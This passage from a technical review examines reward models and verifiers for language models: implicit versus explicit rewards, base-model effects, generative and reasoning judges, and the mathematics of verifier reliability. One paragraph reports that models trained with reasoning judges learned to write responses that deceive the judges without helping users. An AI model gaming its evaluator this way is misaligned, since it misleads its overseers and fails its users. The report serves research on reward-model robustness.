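| Chat | Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
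| Chat | Chat, translated into French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | Chat, translated into Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | Code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

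The explicit reward did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. Its lead was larger for paraphrases than for translations, even though a translation changes nearly every word. The coefficient above may explain this, since an English synonym competes directly with the original word, while a French word is rarely a likely alternative in an English sentence.

When the subject changed, the implicit reward was often better, by 22 points in one case. The token account doesn't explain this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave it unexplained. Their results therefore don't support a general rule that explicit rewards are better for evaluation.

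They did rule out two other possible causes of the implicit reward's weakness. The gap between it and the explicit reward remained when they trained the explicit reward on every token's hidden state instead of only the last token's, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

Swamy and colleagues' ROUGE-L experiment fits the token account as well as it fits their own. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a judge that depends on exact words should not be at a disadvantage. Their two-word test is harder to explain with the token account, because two-word summaries can also be paraphrased.

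The trained verdict is the most informative test of the suspicion about next-token training. Its reward is a next-token probability, and it is trained with the next-token loss on "Yes" and "No". Yet it handled changes of wording about as well as the explicit reward did, with a perfect score on the paraphrased agreements. It never has to predict the answer's own tokens, so the answer affects its score mainly through the hidden state. Representations learned by next-token prediction can therefore support good judging. A developer who expects varied wording should avoid scoring answers by adding up the probabilities of their tokens.

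### What the base model contributes

If the judge relies on hidden states from pretraining, the choice of network should matter. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, built explicit reward models on 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, trained each on the same small dataset and tested them on RewardBench. At the time, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench's public ranking used Llama 3 models. Replacing the Llama model with the best alternative of similar size improved the score by 3 to 14 per cent, and models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently ahead.

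They also built reward models on successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B as it went through the Tulu 3 project's post-training stages. These were fine-tuning on good responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

| Network after | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
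| DPO | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

With a little preference training, the pretrained-only network was good at judging reasoning but close to chance on difficult chat comparisons. Fine-tuning on good responses gave the largest improvement, 11 points. This stage normally uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the gain came from better data without a new objective. The two later stages, which trained the network on judgments of its responses, made it a slightly worse starting point for a judge. These results come from one series of models, and Ahrabian and colleagues found the drop in reasoning surprising because the last stage was meant to improve mathematics.

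Scores on ordinary benchmarks roughly predict which language models will make good reward models. Ahrabian and colleagues examined 33 benchmarks, and many had a correlation of at least 0.8 with reward model performance. ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, was the best predictor. But even benchmarks that correlated highly across all 40 models were little help in picking the best few. A formula that combined two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters identified on average 18 per cent more of the top models than the best single benchmark did.

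Information about pretraining data improved the predictions further. Developers rarely publish that data, so Ahrabian and colleagues estimated its content from the average log-probability that each network assigned to a million documents, including code, books, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Adding these estimates to the formula cut its average error from 3.2 to 1.7 per cent. However, a network that is better at next-token prediction will assign documents a higher probability whether or not it has seen them, so the improvement could reflect the quality of the network's predictions as much as the content of its training data.

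Pretraining also affects which responses a reward model prefers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then compared the highest and lowest scorers. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differed systematically in the values expressed by their highest-scoring tokens. The log-probabilities of the two base models, treated as implicit rewards, differed in the same way. The biases appeared again in new reward models trained with the source and amount of preference data held constant. Some preferences from pretraining evidently remain after the token-prediction layer is removed, so a developer who switches to a more accurate base model may also change the reward model's values.

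## Verifiers that reason, and what a verifier is worth

A scalar reward model scores a solution in one pass, so it can't stop to redo a calculation. A next-token model can do its working in writing. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained verifiers that go through a solution step by step and then answer the question "Is the answer correct?" with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several written checks because any one of them may contain a mistake:

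$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_k)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the solution and $v_k$ is one of $K$ checks, usually 32. Training used the ordinary next-token loss on checks that ended in the right verdict, which made judging the same kind of task as pretraining. The method still needs labels. For the mathematics problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks using a reference solution, and the researchers discarded those with wrong verdicts.

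In one problem, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each, with 20 per cent off for buying both. The solution put the price of the pair at 8 dollars instead of 16. A scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier worked out the right price and scored it 0.0015.

Using the generative verifier to choose among solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73 to 93.4 per cent. Its lead over a scalar verifier was much smaller than that gain. When both verifiers were trained only on grade-school problems and used to choose among 32 answers to each university mathematics question, accuracy was 56.1 per cent with the generative verifier and 53.0 per cent with the scalar one.

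Most of that lead came from the written checks. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately roughly matched or slightly beat the scalar verifier. The checks also gave the verifier more to learn from than a bare label. Adding correct solutions to the training text improved the verdicts on every task, although adding too many made them worse. Training a model to produce answers can therefore help it judge them.

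### The price of written checks

If a check takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as a solution, then generating $S$ solutions and checking each one $V$ times takes $S(1 + \lambda V)$ times as many tokens as generating one solution. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned verifiers with $\lambda = 2$, so one solution with 32 checks used as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions. For the same number of solutions, the verifier did better than a majority vote, which needs no verifier. But it needed 8 times as much compute to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8 per cent. Hard problems benefited most, with relative gains of up to 30 per cent.

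In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared a scalar verifier with Heimdall, a generative one. Scoring 32 solutions to a competition problem with the scalar verifier added 2 per cent to the compute used to write them. Checking each solution once with Heimdall took about 76 times as much compute as scoring it. Much of that difference is due to size, because Heimdall has 32 billion parameters and the scalar verifier has 1.5 billion.

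The table shows accuracy in per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Choice among 32 solutions | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| A single solution, no choice | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Most common answer | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Highest scalar score | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by scalar scores | 68.8 | 65.0 |

On the mathematics, the scalar verifier alone did worse than the vote, because a large pool is likely to contain a wrong solution with a very high score. Weighting the vote by the scores worked better than either method alone. Combining scores and votes also beat Heimdall at small budgets. Heimdall overtook it only at budgets slightly larger than needed to write 32 solutions, where further solutions helped little.

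Scalar models have also improved, so comparing against an old one would overstate the value of writing. On JudgeBench, a test with difficult answer pairs, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists an older scalar model with 8 billion parameters at 62.9 per cent and a newer one of the same size at 73.4 per cent.

### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Developers can reward a judge for correct verdicts and let it find its own way of reasoning, instead of giving it written checks to imitate. The judges in *J1* (2025) learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and compare the responses. Training also rewarded them for consistency, to reduce bias towards whichever response came first. They did better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without checkable answers, but worse on tasks with them.

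In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges from the same Qwen3 models, with and without written reasoning. The goal was to agree with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, whose ratings they used as ground truth. When choosing the better of two responses, the 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b 94.8 per cent of the time with reasoning and 90.0 per cent without.

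Longer reasoning helped when the judges rated one response at a time. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, judges with 8 billion parameters scored 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. A judge with 14 billion parameters and no reasoning scored 87.8, so using a larger model can make up for much of the missing reasoning.

The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning. The reinforcement learning that followed mostly stopped them from producing malformed output and was not the main source of these gains. Judges that skipped the imitation stage agreed less with the larger model (86.0 instead of 89.3 at 8 billion parameters).

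Both kinds of judge failed when Liu and colleagues used them to train other models. As models trained with non-reasoning judges earned higher scores from those judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained with reasoning judges earned higher scores from both their training judge and gpt-oss-120b, but only because they had learned to write responses that deceive judges without helping the user. A judge's high agreement on a fixed test did not prevent a model trained with it from learning to exploit it.

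Smaller comparisons suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on model size. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters more accurate, and about 6 per cent more consistent in tests of bias. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), larger models already judged better without reasoning, so the room for improvement shrank as models grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Developers can also combine written reasoning with a scalar score. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains the reasoning specifically to make the score that follows more accurate, and reports better results than with scalar, generative or earlier hybrid models.

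### What a verifier buys

Suppose a share $p$ of a generator's answers to a question is right, and a verifier accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. The probability that an accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1 - p)f}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, the verifier accepts 18 of the 20 right answers in every 100 and 16 of the 80 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right with probability 18/34, or 0.53. Lowering $f$ to 0.05 reduces the accepted wrong answers to 4 and raises the probability to 18/22, or 0.82. Raising $t$ to 1 while keeping $f$ at 0.2 would raise it only to 0.56. Subtracting $p$ from any of these probabilities gives the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues measured.

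The odds that an accepted answer is right are $\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$. The table keeps $t$ at 0.9, so if a harder question cuts the odds of a right answer, $\frac{p}{1-p}$, to a tenth of what they were, $f$ must also fall to a tenth to give the same reliability.

| Right answers from the generator | Right among accepted, $f = 0.2$ | Right among accepted, $f = 0.05$ | $f$ needed for 90% |
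|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 95% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 53% | 82% | 0.025 |
| 2% | 8% | 27% | 0.002 |
| 0.2% | 0.9% | 3% | 0.0002 |

A verifier that works well on easy questions can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this effect. When experts rechecked solutions that a verifier had accepted, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts a question had needed.

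Drawing more samples doesn't remove this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a system that draws $N$ answers and submits a random one of those accepted, or none if the verifier rejects them all. Writing $s$ for the share of answers accepted, $pt + (1-p)f$, its chance of success is

$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1 - (1 - s)^N\right)$$

With $p = 0.2$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, this is 0.18 for one sample, 0.52 for four and 0.80 for 16, and it never exceeds 0.82. With one sample, using the verifier is worse than submitting the answer unchecked, which would succeed 20 per cent of the time. In Iyengar's data on real software problems, filtering a single attempt through a verifier also lowered the share of problems fixed, from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because there was no second attempt to replace a correct fix that the verifier rejected.

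*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) points out that with many samples, missing some right answers matters less than accepting wrong ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had shown how much success can depend on selecting the right sample. As the number of samples grew, the chance that at least one was right rose faster than the success rate of majority voting or a reward model. In Iyengar's analysis of the paper's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced a right answer to 98 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43 per cent.

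### Errors that generator and verifier share

The rate $f$ depends on the generator as well as the verifier, because it is an average over the wrong answers the generator writes. Suppose a verifier accepts only 1 per cent of random wrong answers to "What is 17 times 23?", but accepts 381 90 per cent of the time because it tends to make the same mistake as the generator. If 381 makes up half of the generator's wrong answers, $f$ is 0.455. With $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.9$, accepted answers are then right 33 per cent of the time, compared with the 96 per cent expected from the verifier's error rate on random wrong answers.

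Lu and colleagues found signs of such overlap in real models. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the solver's. Different verifiers also share errors. In Iyengar's data on MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Asking more judges then does little good. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. The ratio $t/f$ fell slightly, so the extra judgements did not help. On GPQA, where most judges rejected more of the wrong answers, nine judgements cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised success with 64 samples by 4.8 percentage points.

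A fixed verifier can accept a larger share of wrong answers when they come from a better generator. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 1.5 per cent of wrong programs from the small model Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's wrong programs were probably closer to correct. Sixteen of 19 reward models also accepted a larger share of wrong answers from a stronger generator when the cut-off was fixed. That difference disappeared once Iyengar reset the cut-off for each generator so that 90 per cent of its right answers passed.

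Average rates can mislead too, because the formula applies to one question at a time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96 per cent of them, but they actually did for 61 per cent. On GPQA, the judges' error rates also varied with difficulty, and ignoring this made the predicted benefit of extra judgements about twice as large as the real one.

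### Choosing a verifier

Executable checks are usually the best choice when they exist, since their results don't depend on how convincing an answer looks. They still need good tests, as the HumanEval figures show. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends these checks by training judges to write and run code while they assess an answer.

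When no program can check the answer, a scalar score combined with a vote is a starting point that takes little compute. Written checks make most sense for hard questions and large budgets. A system can also decide case by case, as in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), which makes five parallel runs and writes out its reasoning only if they agree too little.

Using the same weights for generator and verifier saves memory, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the two tasks can help each other in training. But it also makes the generator and verifier more likely to make the same errors. A reasoning model's own checks may be less useful than they appear, since *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) cites analyses in which most apparent self-checking had little effect on the final answer. A verifier from another model family is safer when accepting a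 wrong answer has serious consequences.

When verifying an answer takes much more effort than ranking it, developers can use a ranker to decide which answers to verify. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the best policy when the ranker's scores are informative. Suppose that writing and scoring an answer takes 1 unit of effort and verifying it takes 10. Suppose also that one answer in ten gets a high score, and that 60 per cent of these pass verification, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. If developers verify every answer, they use 11 units per answer and 7.8 per cent pass, so finding one that passes takes 141 units on average. If they verify only the high scorers, they use an average of 2 units per answer written, and 6 per cent of all answers score high and pass, so finding one that passes takes 33 units on average.

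The optimal rule is to verify an answer if its chance of passing exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which satisfies

$$c_{\text{ver}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(h(R) - \tau, 0)\right] = \tau\,c_{\text{rew}}$$

where $h(R)$ is the chance that an answer with score $R$ passes, $c_{\text{ver}}$ is the cost of verifying and $c_{\text{rew}}$ is the cost of writing and scoring. In the example, $\tau$ is 0.3.

Developers rarely know $h$, so Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm starts with a small pool of answers and repeatedly enlarges it, verifying the highest-ranked ones each time. They prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum if a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. In practice, the cheapest fixed policy that solved the same problems cost 2.9 times as much as the algorithm on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. The guarantee covers only cost and holds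 only if the expensive verifier is always right, so false acceptances still need separate attention.

### A verifier on a diffusion model's own weights

Diffusion models can in principle revise what they have written, so a good verifier should be especially useful for them. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first studied errors in small sudokus. A simple classifier on the model's internal activity distinguished wrong cells from right ones better than the model's confidence did. But when the researchers erased exactly the wrong cells in 77 failed puzzles and let the model fill them in again, it fixed only 6, because the surrounding text still supported the mistake.

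Their verifier, DiVR, therefore triggers rewrites of whole blocks. It adds a small output layer and an adapter to the generator's frozen network. The adapter is a set of extra weights about 1 per cent of the network's size. They trained DiVR on the generator's own solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. After each block of 32 tokens, DiVR scores the unfinished text. If the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four alternatives, and the system keeps the original block unless an alternative scores higher.

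Oh and colleagues also kept the rewriting procedure fixed and changed only the score that controlled it. The generator was LLaDA-8B-Base, fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions.

| Score | Accuracy on GSM8K | Cost relative to no rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 1.0 |
| The model's confidence | 72.2% | 2.45 |
| Prompted "yes" or "no" | 67.9% | 3.62 |
| Trained output layer, no adapter | 74.2% | 3.07 |
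| DiVR | 78.8% | 2.10 |

Prompting the model for a verdict was useless, but an output layer trained on the same unchanged network improved accuracy by 5.5 points. As with next-token models, prompting failed to extract information that the network held. This may be because the base model had no general instruction tuning. Choosing the finished solution with the highest log-probability out of four gave 68.5 per cent, no better than choosing at random, while DiVR's choice gave 82.2 per cent.

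### Separating a weak objective from a weak readout

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the probability a model gave to another model's solution was a far better guide to correctness than its answer when asked whether the solution was right. A fair test of pretraining objectives therefore needs several readouts from each model:

1. Collect answers from the generator whose work the verifier will judge, and label them with a program or experts. Keep the test questions separate from the training questions.
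2. Take judgements from one base model in five ways: the probability of the final answer, a prompted verdict, an output layer on the frozen network, the same layer with an adapter, and a trained written verdict. Give all the trained readouts the same labels.
3. Train the same output layer and adapter on a network with random weights, to measure what the labels teach without pretraining. Include a rule that uses only length.
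4. Report $t$ and $f$ separately for easy and hard questions, along with the compute each readout used.
5. Repeat everything with an otherwise matched base model that had a different objective.

Measuring a low $f$ takes many wrong answers. In the earlier table, a verifier needs an $f$ of 0.002 when 2 per cent of answers are right. Being 95 per cent confident that $f$ is below that takes about 1,500 wrong answers, even if the verifier accepts none of them.

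| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The prompted verdict is poor but the frozen network's output layer is good | Weak readout |
| Only the readouts with further training of the network are good | Pretraining left the information hard to extract, or the labels supplied it |
| Every readout is worse on one base model than on its matched partner | Weak objective |
| Every readout is poor on both base models | Missing knowledge or too few labels |
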